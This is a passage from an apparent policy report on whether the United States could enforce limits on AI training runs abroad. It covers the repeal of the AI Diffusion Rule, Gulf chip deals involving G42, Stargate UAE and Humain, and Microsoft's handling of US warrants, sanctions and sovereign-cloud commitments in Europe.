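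### Objections and replies

Oracle attacked the plan before BIS published it. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at the company, argued in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (2024) that the rule would hand most of the world's AI projects to China. His *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025) called the draft "wildly overbroad" and one of the most destructive rules ever to hit the American technology industry. Virtualization Review (2025) reported that trade groups for chipmakers and their equipment suppliers also complained to President Biden.

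Nvidia published its own statement against the rule, contrasting it with the first Trump administration's technology policy. The company complained that officials had drafted more than 200 pages in secret. Nvidia had an interest in opposing the rule, because the country allowances would have limited its sales to both hyperscalers and local operators.

Microsoft objected less strongly than Oracle. Its president, Brad Smith, said in January that the company could meet the security standards, and in February he asked the new administration to keep those standards but drop the quantity limits. Microsoft's size may partly explain the difference, since 7% of its chips was a much larger number than 7% of Oracle's.

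Many partner governments resented their place in the second group. Only ten of the EU's 27 members could buy chips freely. The European Commission objected to this and said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. A company in Warsaw would have faced limits that a company in Berlin would not, although the EU is a single market and Poland is a NATO ally.

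The Biden White House replied that the United States should not move such an important technology offshore, and that the world's AI should run on "American rails", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia blasts Biden’s new AI restrictions as ‘misguided’*. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo argued that the rule balanced security risks against allies' wish to share the technology's benefits, as quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*. BIS also did not restrict access to finished models, so customers in Poland or India could still use the best American AI over the internet.

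The critics' complaint about secrecy had some merit, because BIS issued the rule without first publishing a proposal, but it allowed 120 days for comments before companies had to comply. Trade Compliance Resource Hub also cites news reports that Biden officials said they had consulted Trump's team.

The disagreement about China was more serious. Breaking Defense (2025) compared the critics' prediction to what happened in the drone market, which Chinese manufacturers arguably captured after the United States restricted drone exports. The argument was weak for AI chips in 2025, because Huawei made only a small share of the world's supply and Chinese developers wanted more chips than they could get. It would have become stronger if Chinese factories had caught up while the American limits stayed in place.

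### From non-enforcement to repeal

On May 13, 2025, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its enforcement officials not to enforce it in the meantime. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave two main reasons: the rule burdened companies, and it damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status". Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that Nvidia welcomed the decision.

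Because a press release can't repeal a regulation, the rule remained legally in effect for another eighteen months. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the auditors at GAO to look into it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule was still in effect, and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress first. GAO could not make BIS enforce the rule, but the law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that they might still face penalties, because the government has five years to bring a case under ECRA.

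Companies were also unsure whether they still needed a license to supply the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. That requirement dated from 2023, but the Diffusion Rule had rewritten it. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that companies still needed the license, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026).

BIS finally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, as part of the remote access rule. The repeal removed the controls on model weights and several license exceptions, though Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the exception for companies that manufacture or store chips.

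### Why Washington dropped the rule

Corporate pressure alone was not enough to stop the rule. Oracle and the trade groups objected before publication, but the Biden administration went ahead. The new administration did abandon the rule, but only after almost four months in office, during which the companies continued to lobby. Glueck published another attack, *America Last* (2025), two weeks after the inauguration, and industry executives testified in the Senate shortly before the announcement in May. They may well have persuaded the administration to abandon the rule instead of making the amendments Microsoft had suggested.

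But the Trump administration had its own reasons. It wanted to sell American AI technology abroad, and it was willing to go against Nvidia. In April 2025 it restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, and relented only in the summer.

The deals some partners could offer probably mattered more than partners' complaints. President Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement, at the start of a Gulf tour that brought large chip deals. Poland and Switzerland had objected since January without getting an exemption.

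The change of administration was probably the decisive cause. A second Democratic administration would have heard the same objections but had less reason to disown its predecessor's policy, and it might have exempted more countries or raised the limits. The companies and the new administration largely agreed, so their influence is hard to separate further.

An AI limit would be less vulnerable than the Diffusion Rule in some ways. The rule bound no one in China, so companies could argue that they were losing business to a rival that faced no such limits. That argument would be much weaker if China had signed the same agreement. BIS issued the rule alone, but Congress could write an AI limit into a statute, which BIS could not repeal. A president could still decline to enforce it, and American operators would have more influence over that decision than foreign ones because they can lobby in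 Washington as major American employers and investors.

Nobody knows whether the hyperscalers would have obeyed the placement limits. They had good reason to, since losing their status would have reduced their access to chips, and Microsoft had said it could meet the security standards. But obeying would have been harder later, when a company close to its 7% limit got an offer from a partner government to build a project that would exceed it.

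## The Gulf: American conditions on data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

Some of the largest offers came from the Gulf, where Saudi Arabia and the UAE provide money, land and electricity, and American companies supply the chips and run many of the machines. Both countries are American partners, not allies. In 2023 BIS began requiring a license to send advanced chips to either country, which let it attach conditions.

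### Microsoft's agreement with G42

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the UAE's leading AI company, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, oversees G42, according to the Associated Press's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). He is also the UAE president's brother, so a dispute with G42 could quickly become a dispute with the Emirati government.

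G42 gave up its Huawei equipment to get the deal. It also signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" with Microsoft. Despite the name, only the two companies are parties to it. Microsoft (2024) described the agreement as binding and said both governments had advised on it. In a later account of its Emirati investments, Microsoft wrote that both companies must meet or exceed American standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, and must know who their customers are. None of these requirements limits training, so a G42 customer could pass every identity check and still break a limit on AI training.

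The companies do much of the checking themselves, through a compliance program that Microsoft says follows industry auditing standards. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE and can enforce its own licenses, but it laid off staff in 2025 and lost $20 million from its budget, according to the American Security Project, a Washington think tank. In February 2026, G42 built monitoring to American specifications into its data centers, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. The monitoring could help officials notice a forbidden training run, depending on what it records.

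If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London, the company told Reuters in May 2024. Microsoft could then pursue G42's assets in many countries without relying on Emirati courts. But arbitration usually takes longer than a training run. Microsoft could act faster by cutting off any of its own cloud services that G42 was using. The US government isn't a party to the contract, so it could do neither directly, and Microsoft could decide not to act against a valuable partner.

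### Who builds and runs Stargate UAE

During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the two governments announced a much larger project, a 10-square-mile AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in data centers in the United States, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

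The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that will cost about $30 billion. According to Verdict, G42 is leading construction, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that G42's subsidiary Khazna is developing the site. Nvidia supplies chips, and Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are also partners. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster could serve every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE.

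It is less clear who will rent the rest of the campus. In September 2025 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI were all in talks to do so, but none had signed, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025). Enforcement would depend partly on the form of the lease. If Google rented an empty hall and installed its own machines, it would be the operator. If it bought computing capacity from G42, it could stop its own jobs but not other customers' jobs.

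G42 was also looking for chips from AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm. That would reduce its dependence on Nvidia but not on the US government, because all three companies are American.

### Dividing 500,000 chips a year

The preliminary agreement would have let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year from 2025, according to AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a draft gave a fifth of them to G42 and the rest to American companies, until at least 2027. The total is better supported than the split. Neither figure is in the export rule that BIS issued for the UAE in July 2026.

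Under the reported terms, G42 would get 100,000 chips a year and the American companies would get 400,000. By the end of 2027, G42 would hold 300,000 and the American companies would hold 1.2 million.

The UAE could not have used chips at that rate. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, expects 84 megawatts of new capacity to support about 27,000 chips, or roughly 3.1 kilowatts per chip. At that ratio, a year's imports of 500,000 chips would need about 1.6 gigawatts. Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts, due in 2026, could power only about 64,000 chips, and three years of imports would use nearly all of the campus's 5 gigawatts.

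Giving American companies four-fifths of the chips would not stop G42 from training a very large model on the remaining fifth. Nvidia's GB300 has a peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. Running at 40% of that speed, 100,000 of them would reach a cap of 10^26 operations in less than 12 days.

### Licenses in 2025 and chips in 2026

The licenses came more slowly and in smaller numbers. Microsoft reports its licenses in A100s, an Nvidia chip from 2020, so the last column of the table roughly converts everything to H100s by peak speed.

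| Approved | Recipient | Chips | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under President Biden | Microsoft, in the UAE | 21,500 A100 equivalents | 6,800 |
| September 2025 | Microsoft, in the UAE | 60,400 A100 equivalents, as GB300s | 19,000 |
| November 2025 | G42 | up to 35,000 GB300s | 88,000 |
| November 2025 | Humain | up to 35,000 GB300s | 88,000 |

ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the November figures. Each of those two approvals allowed more than three times as much compute as all of Microsoft's licenses combined, almost the reverse of the split in the draft agreement. But Oracle and other American companies may have had their own licenses, and the company that receives a chip may not be the one that runs it. In January 2026, G42's management expected its first deliveries within months and planned to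 use them to start the first part of Stargate UAE, whose operators are OpenAI and Oracle.

The published conditions are vague. Microsoft refers to "updated and stringent technology safeguards" without listing them. Commerce set security and reporting requirements for G42 and Humain, and the American Security Project has urged BIS to clarify what Gulf companies must do. If G42 put all 35,000 chips into one training run, the run would reach 10^26 operations in about 33 days, so a report every six months, like those in the Diffusion Rule, would probably arrive too late.

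Saudi Arabia's chips are under firmer local control. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that AMD chips in the kingdom were already serving Humain's customers there and abroad in August 2026. In October Humain announced the 84-megawatt expansion with Nvidia. It planned to start installing the chips before the end of the year and add a newer generation in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that an unnamed American customer will get 50 of the 84 megawatts. That would be about 16,000 chips.

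That customer would be a tenant, so Washington could order it to stop its own training run, but the order would not cover a Saudi developer using the other 34 megawatts. Washington has no more leverage through Humain's owners. The kingdom's Public Investment Fund set up the company, and the state oil company Aramco bought 49% of it for $2.6 billion, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026).

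### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

On July 10, 2026, BIS stopped requiring separate licenses for the most important Emirati buyers. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, receive advanced chips without a license. The exemption also covers G42, its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Everyone else in the UAE, including other state-owned companies, still needs a license.

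The rule doesn't limit the number of chips or the size of a training run, and it has no equivalent of the Diffusion Rule's 7% country limit. The recipient and every end user of the chips must be on the approved list, but under BIS's usual treatment of cloud services, a customer who rents computing time remotely probably doesn't count as an end user.

Approved buyers must still obey BIS's separate restrictions on particular users and uses, such as weapons programs. If BIS added AI training above an agreed cap to those restrictions, the rule would cover G42 and even the Emirati government.

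The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on April 6, 2027. To keep them, the companies must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again. BIS did not define the phrase, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to The Next Web, which cites Bloomberg.

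The missing definition could decide how much control Washington gains. If American investors bought most of G42 but left it incorporated in Abu Dhabi, it would resemble Sensor, the Dutch subsidiary that a Dutch court refused to treat as American. ECRA's definition of a United States person would not cover G42, although sanctions written like the Iran program could. If G42 reincorporated in Delaware, Washington could give orders to the parent, but the subsidiary that held the data centers might still be a separate company under Emirati law. In either case, the data centers' staff could still answer to the same national security adviser.

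BIS gave the UAE's help in the war with Iran as one reason for the change. The UAE also reaffirmed a promise to match its spending on data centers at home with investment in American ones, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) that it was unclear what the United States got in return. Combs's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, rejected some of the criticism as inaccurate and argued that the rule would improve AI security.

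### Iranian attacks and the new campus plan

In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and the company's cloud services in the region were still not back to normal in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the Stargate UAE site, which is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where the United States has troops.

The Straits Times reported in September that the UAE would probably replace most of the single campus with a network of data centers around the country. Officials were considering air defenses, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. The first phase would stay where it was, with more protection. G42 said work on the campus was going as planned, and OpenAI also reported good progress. In late October the first 200 megawatts had still not come online, though EconoTimes' *G42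 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) gave 2026 as the expected date.

Dispersing data centers would make an AI limit harder to check. Inspectors could watch a single campus fairly easily, but if the computers were spread out, they would need access to many sites, some of them military and underground. A developer could also divide a training run among several sites if the connections between them were fast enough. An American operator would still see the jobs on its own machines wherever they were, so its records would become more important.

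The war gives each government leverage over the other. The UAE relies partly on American-made air defenses, and the United States uses Emirati bases. Washington could threaten to reduce its protection, as it did with South Korea, but it would be threatening a government it had just rewarded for its help.

### Stopping a forbidden training run

Suppose the United States and the UAE have both signed an agreement limiting AI, and a developer in Abu Dhabi starts a training run that will break it. The Emirati government knows about the run and wants it to finish. Washington's options would depend on whose machines the developer was using. The last row of the table covers the same situation in Saudi Arabia.

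| Location of the run | Who could stop it quickly | What Washington could use | What the host state could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's data centers in the UAE | Microsoft | An order to the parent, or the terms of its licenses | Take over the site |
| Stargate UAE | OpenAI and Oracle | An order to either parent | Have G42 lock out the operators |
| G42's own cloud | G42 | G42's chip approval, and Microsoft's contract if Microsoft cooperates | Tell G42 to continue |
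| Emirati government data centers | The government | Future chip supplies and diplomatic pressure | Refuse |
| Humain's data centers | Humain | Humain's chip license | Tell Humain to continue |

Stargate UAE is the most favorable case for Washington after Microsoft's own data centers. The President could order Oracle under IEEPA to stop serving the developer, and Oracle could probably stop the run remotely. But the UAE could respond more easily than France did in 1982, because G42 is already building the site. Emirati engineers could enter the halls and try to restart the run, although they might lack the operators' software and passwords.

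If the developer rented from G42 instead, there would be no American operator to receive the order. BIS could withdraw G42's approval and Microsoft could start arbitration, but neither would interrupt a 33-day run. American suppliers could also refuse updates and repairs, but that would hurt G42 more over the following year than over the following month.

A run in a government data center would closely resemble the nuclear cases, and Washington would have to pressure the government itself. The July rule makes such a run more likely because the Emirati armed forces can now buy advanced chips without a license.

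Both countries would take a threat to withhold chips seriously. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) describes the Gulf's plans as a huge bet on Nvidia, and Humain wants to build more than 6 gigawatts of capacity, according to the Saudi newspaper Al Eqtisadiah (2026). A government with most of its data centers still to build has much more to lose from an embargo than from abandoning one model. But this leverage will shrink as the two countries install more chips, and a government that considered the model vital to its security might accept an embargo to keep it.

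### Commercial stakes in leniency

These arrangements can be read as bringing compute under American law that might otherwise have been Chinese. G42 gave up Huawei, accepted monitoring and may become American. It would have had less reason to make these concessions without the American offer. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, which draws on a visit that the Emirati embassy helped arrange, reports that Emirati officials described themselves as "decoupling" from China in AI, though they wanted to keep broader economic ties with both China and the United States. American companies could also stop a forbidden run on any machines they operate.

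The other reading is that the same companies would lose a lot of money by strictly enforcing an AI limit. Microsoft plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, including about $10 billion on data centers and equipment, which the host state could seize. OpenAI is to help run Stargate UAE. It signed several more agreements in Abu Dhabi in the fall of 2026, while funds in the region were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). A company in that position could lobby Washington not to issue a direct order, even if it would obey one.

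The American government would have its own reasons to hesitate. BIS values Emirati investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion, and the UAE has promised another $1.4 trillion. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned in *Don’t Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (2025) that the United States could come to depend on the Gulf for AI as it once did for oil. If American developers were training their own models in Abu Dhabi, a confrontation over one Emirati training run could put all that work at risk.

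The most serious allegations concern President Trump's family. Four days before the inauguration in January 2025, Emirati-linked investors put $500 million into World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency company, according to Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*. ServerNews, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts their stake at 49% and adds that Trump's financial disclosures showed $263 million from selling part of the company. The Democrats say Sheikh Tahnoun backed the investment and count at least ten later policy decisions that benefited the UAE.

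A second connection is MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment company. MGX used World Liberty's digital currency to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). In the July rule, BIS said it intended to "favorably review" license applications for chips and servers involving MGX. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said the arrangement looked like a possible "illegal pay-to-play scheme". The White House has denied any conflict of interest, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

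The payments and the policy decisions are much better documented than any link between them, and the decisions have other possible explanations. The Biden administration had also backed Microsoft's deal with G42, as CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* notes, and the UAE helped the United States in a war shortly before the July rule. The investors also didn't get everything they wanted quickly. G42 waited six months after the May 2025 agreement for its first large license, and its current approval is temporary. Still, a president whose family has received Emirati money would have a personal reason to be lenient in a dispute with the UAE. China or any other party to an AI limit could reasonably doubt that he would enforce it against Abu Dhabi.

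A company's ordinary commercial interests can also help enforcement, as Westinghouse's did in South Korea. A hyperscaler might press the UAE to stop a run if it would otherwise lose its own supply of chips for the whole country, but only if it believed Washington would carry out the threat. A smaller test will come in April 2027, when BIS must decide whether to let G42's approval lapse if G42 is still Emirati. Morgan Lewis expects the July rule to become a template for other Gulf countries, so Humain and the Saudi government will have reason to watch what BIS does.

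## Microsoft in Europe: search warrants, sanctions and sovereign clouds

Microsoft worked closely with the US government on the G42 deal. In Europe, it has fought one US order in court for years, and another led to a customer losing his email account. Both cases involved email, not AI training, but they give some idea of how a hyperscaler responds to a US order about a customer in a friendly country.

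### The emails in Dublin

In December 2013 a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft email account that prosecutors had linked to drug trafficking. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which it kept in Dublin. It stored customers' mail near the country they gave when they signed up.

Prosecutors argued that the emails' location didn't matter, since Microsoft employees could retrieve them without leaving the United States. A company that receives a subpoena has to produce documents under its control even if they are abroad. Microsoft replied that a warrant is different because it authorizes a search, and an American judge can't authorize a search in Ireland. It said prosecutors should ask the Irish authorities for help under a treaty between the two countries. Ireland told the appeals court that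 it would consider such a request as quickly as possible.

Microsoft lost in the lower court and agreed to a contempt ruling so that it could appeal. In July 2016 a federal appeals court ruled in its favor, using the *Morrison* test for whether a statute applies abroad. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 did not mention data in other countries. The judges decided that the statute focused on customers' privacy, which would be invaded in Dublin, where Microsoft would collect the emails. The court's judges later split 4–4 on whether to rehear the case, so the ruling stood.

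The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in February 2018. In March, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers to produce data wherever they store it. Microsoft had supported the bill. Prosecutors obtained a new warrant under the law, and in April the Court dismissed the case because there was nothing left to decide.

Microsoft had kept the emails from prosecutors for more than four years because of a gap in a statute, and Congress closed the gap with one provision in a spending bill. Microsoft also faced little penalty for refusing, since it had agreed on the terms of the contempt ruling with prosecutors. A hyperscaler could make the same argument against a compute cap that didn't mention data centers abroad.

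### What the CLOUD Act compels

The CLOUD Act applies to email and cloud companies that are subject to American jurisdiction, which can include a foreign company that does enough business in the United States. These companies must preserve or disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", even if they store it abroad. Prosecutors still need the right legal process, which for reading a customer's emails is generally a warrant. A judge will issue one only if there is probable cause to believe the emails contain evidence of a crime. The act doesn't require a company to be able to decrypt its customers' data.

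Under the CLOUD Act's own procedure, a company has 14 days to ask a judge to cancel or narrow an order. It must reasonably believe that the customer is not American and does not live in the United States, and that obeying would create a material risk of breaking the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States under the act. The judge then weighs factors including each government's interests, the penalties the company could face abroad, the customer's ties to the United States and whether prosecutors could get the evidence another way.

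Britain and Australia were the first countries to make such agreements. If the data is in a country without one, the company can still ask the judge to consider foreign law under the older doctrine of comity, but it has no right under the act to have the order canceled.

None of this lets prosecutors stop a customer from using a computer. The act is about data, so it could help Washington prove that a developer had broken an AI limit, but not interrupt the training run. If Congress made breaking such a limit a crime, prosecutors could seek the hyperscaler's rental records and perhaps a copy of the model, but the developer would still have the original.

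### The prosecutor's email account

Sanctions are closer to what Washington would need, because they forbid companies from serving particular people. On February 6, 2025, President Trump used IEEPA to authorize sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defense minister. A week later, the Treasury added the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, to its sanctions list. Americans could no longer provide services to him, and the president's order applied this ban "notwithstanding any contract" signed earlier.

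The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft gave a different account, saying it had been in contact with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection" of the sanctioned official and had never stopped or suspended its services to the court as a whole.

Khan lost access to Microsoft's services in both accounts, but it is unclear from them whether Microsoft disabled his account or the court's own administrators did so to avoid putting everyone else's service at risk. If the court did it, Microsoft can truthfully say it did not cut off its customer, but the court would hardly have disconnected its own prosecutor without the sanctions.

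Europe resisted much less than it had in the 1982 pipeline dispute. The Dutch government, which hosts and supports the court, did not requisition Microsoft's services as France had requisitioned Dresser's. The EU had not added the new sanctions to the list in its blocking regulation. Khan could also switch to another email provider immediately. A host state would have more reason to intervene if a US order threatened a model that its leading AI company had spent months training.

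American sanctions can also cut someone off from companies not named in the sanctions order. The United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, in August 2025, and he later told *Le Monde* that he had lost accounts with companies including Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal. A hyperscaler might drop a sanctioned AI developer sooner than the law required, to avoid risking a penalty.

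In October 2025 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Zendis, a company owned by the German government. The court had about 1,800 workstations. US sanctions had affected one man's account, and as a result Microsoft stood to lose most of its business with the court. If the court completes the change, later sanctions will affect it less. A large AI developer that relies on 50,000 Nvidia chips couldn't switch so easily, because the chips have no open-source substitute.

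### The Israeli unit that Microsoft cut off itself

A hyperscaler can also end a customer's service under its own contract. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with two Israeli publications, reported that Israel's military intelligence Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in Europe. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On September 25 the company announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. It said it had not looked at the customer's content but had found evidence supporting the report in its own business records, including evidence that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands.

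No government had ordered Microsoft to act. A company can therefore detect at least some forbidden uses from its records and act on them, as Heim and colleagues proposed for compute. But Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli military that spring and found no violation, and it acted 50 days after the newspaper's report. By then, according to the *Guardian*, the unit had moved up to 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Dutch data center. A developer with copies of its model could also move to another provider if it found enough available chips.

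### Microsoft's promise to go to court

On April 30, 2025, two weeks before the news about Khan's account, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced commitments to Europe. The company would expand its European data center capacity by 40% in two years and put its European data centers under a board of European nationals. If any government ordered it to suspend or stop cloud operations in Europe, it would "promptly and vigorously contest" the order, in court if necessary. It promised to write that commitment into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission.

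Microsoft also said it would arrange for European partners to keep services running if a court upheld such an order, and would store backup copies of its code in Switzerland for them to use. Amazon has made a similar promise to contest orders. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford University survey, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) see these promises as an implicit admission that the companies' European services are still subject to American jurisdiction. In June 2025 a lawyer for Microsoft France told French senators under oath that he could not guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without France's consent.

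A promise to contest an American order doesn't commit Microsoft to disobeying it. Filing a lawsuit doesn't suspend the order, so Microsoft would have to obey from the first day unless a judge blocked the order during the case. To get that block, Microsoft would need to show that it would probably win and that waiting would cause harm the court couldn't repair later. The judge would also weigh the public interest, and judges usually defer to the President on national security.

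Microsoft's chances in court would depend partly on which statute the government used. Congress exempted ECRA from the law that companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies, so Microsoft would mostly have to argue that BIS had violated the Constitution or had no power to issue the order. IEEPA leaves more room for a challenge, though courts don't always act quickly. Importers had been paying President Trump's tariffs for about a year when the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that IEEPA did not authorize them. In the 2020 TikTok dispute, however, a judge blocked a ban on new downloads hours before it was due to begin.

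A short delay could be enough to defeat an AI limit. An emergency restraining order usually lasts up to 14 days, and a judge can extend it for another 14. In the British example, where the developer's training run would pass the cap in three weeks, an order lasting 28 days would let the run finish even if Microsoft later lost the case. Congress could reduce this risk by writing the AI limit into a statute with a fast appeals process, or by letting regulators pause a run while a court considers the case.

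Microsoft's promise might not cover that run, because it concerns orders to suspend cloud operations in Europe, and an order to stop one customer's job is much narrower. The sanctions on Khan did not require Microsoft to suspend its European cloud, and Microsoft did not challenge them in court. A private developer's contract may also not include the promise. Even if it does, IEEPA protects companies from liability in American courts for obeying orders issued under it in good faith. The developer would have to sue in Europe, where a judge need not accept that defense.

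Customers who sue at home can get quick results. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within about a week. But Microsoft was under less legal pressure to apply European sanctions in India than it would be to obey an order from the US government.

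### How sovereign clouds change control

A sovereign cloud is a cloud service set up so that the host state, not a foreign government, controls its data and operation. Companies use the term loosely. Meinhardt and colleagues group the American hyperscalers' products by who operates them and how disconnected they are from the company's worldwide network.

In the simplest version of a sovereign cloud, the American company still owns and runs everything but restricts where data goes and who can see it. Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud lets customers keep their encryption keys outside Microsoft's systems, so that Microsoft can't read their stored data. This is a good defense against a CLOUD Act warrant but not against an order to stop a training run, because Microsoft can turn off the machines without reading the data.

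Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud is physically and logically separate from Amazon's other data centers, and only EU residents operate it. Amazon still owns it through German subsidiaries, so Washington could order the parent company to shut down a job there. If the separation works as intended, engineers in Seattle could not do that without help from the staff in Germany. German directors might refuse, as Fruehauf's French directors did, and Washington could then punish the parent company but not stop the job.

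In other cases a European company owns and operates the cloud using American software. Bleu, a joint venture between the French companies Orange and Capgemini, runs on Microsoft's Azure software, and S3NS, which the French defense company Thales controls, runs on Google's. Both aim to meet SecNumCloud, France's strictest cloud security standard, which limits non-European shareholders to 24% each and 39% together. An order to Microsoft would not cover Bleu, but it could make Microsoft stop updating and supporting its software. Without that help, Bleu would become less secure over time, but it would probably keep working for longer than a training run takes.

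Some governments go further and install a disconnected system in their own buildings, mostly for defense and intelligence work. An American company may supply the hardware and software, but local staff with security clearances run the system, which may have no internet connection. Meinhardt and colleagues note doubts about how isolated some of these systems are. If a system is truly isolated, no one in the United States can remotely stop a job running on it.

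The table compares these designs. The EU's proposed cloud law would sort services into four levels, and the last column gives the highest level each design could plausibly reach.

| Design | Example | What an American order could do to a running job | Highest EU level |
|---|---|---|---|
| American-owned and run, with added controls | Microsoft Sovereign Public Cloud | Stop it remotely | 1 |
| American-owned, run separately by European staff | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Stop it if local staff cooperate | 2, if the parent can't make local staff comply |
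| European-owned and run, on American software | Bleu, S3NS | Cut off updates and support while it continues | 3 |
| Disconnected system in a government building | Google Distributed Cloud | Cut off updates and spare parts while it continues | Depends on the operator and software |
| European-owned and run, on software it controls | A European provider's own cloud | Block new chips while it continues | 4 |

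All five designs can use American chips, so Washington could restrict future supplies in every case. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) concludes that almost no country could control every part of its AI supply chain. Their institutions, Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies, receive money from several American hyperscalers, which benefit if governments give up on full independence. Even so, the conclusion is hard to dispute, at least for chips.

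Meinhardt and colleagues report that sovereign clouds are more expensive and more complicated to run than a hyperscaler's ordinary cloud. A developer training a large model would therefore have a reason to stay with the ordinary cloud unless it expected the US government to interfere or its own government paid the difference.

### The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act

On June 3, 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act*, which would require cloud services bought by public bodies in the EU to meet set levels of independence from foreign control. The Commission's reasons include the EU cloud market's dependence on three non-European hyperscalers, which hold more than 70% of it. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered.

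Nearly every company selling cloud services to the public sector would have to reach level 1, which mainly means having a European establishment and keeping its equipment and customers' data in the EU. Companies could assess themselves. National governments would decide which more sensitive public work needs level 2, 3 or 4, and independent auditors would check providers at those levels every year.

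American companies could still qualify for Level 2, but on demanding terms. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would require a provider under foreign control to show that neither the foreign government nor the parent company could disrupt the service. The parent also could not make the provider obey foreign sanctions or embargoes unless they were legitimate under EU or national law. Microsoft would therefore have to give up its ability to shut down the service from the United States, the power that would make it useful to Washington after a breach. Its present public cloud seems unlikely to pass an honest audit on this point.

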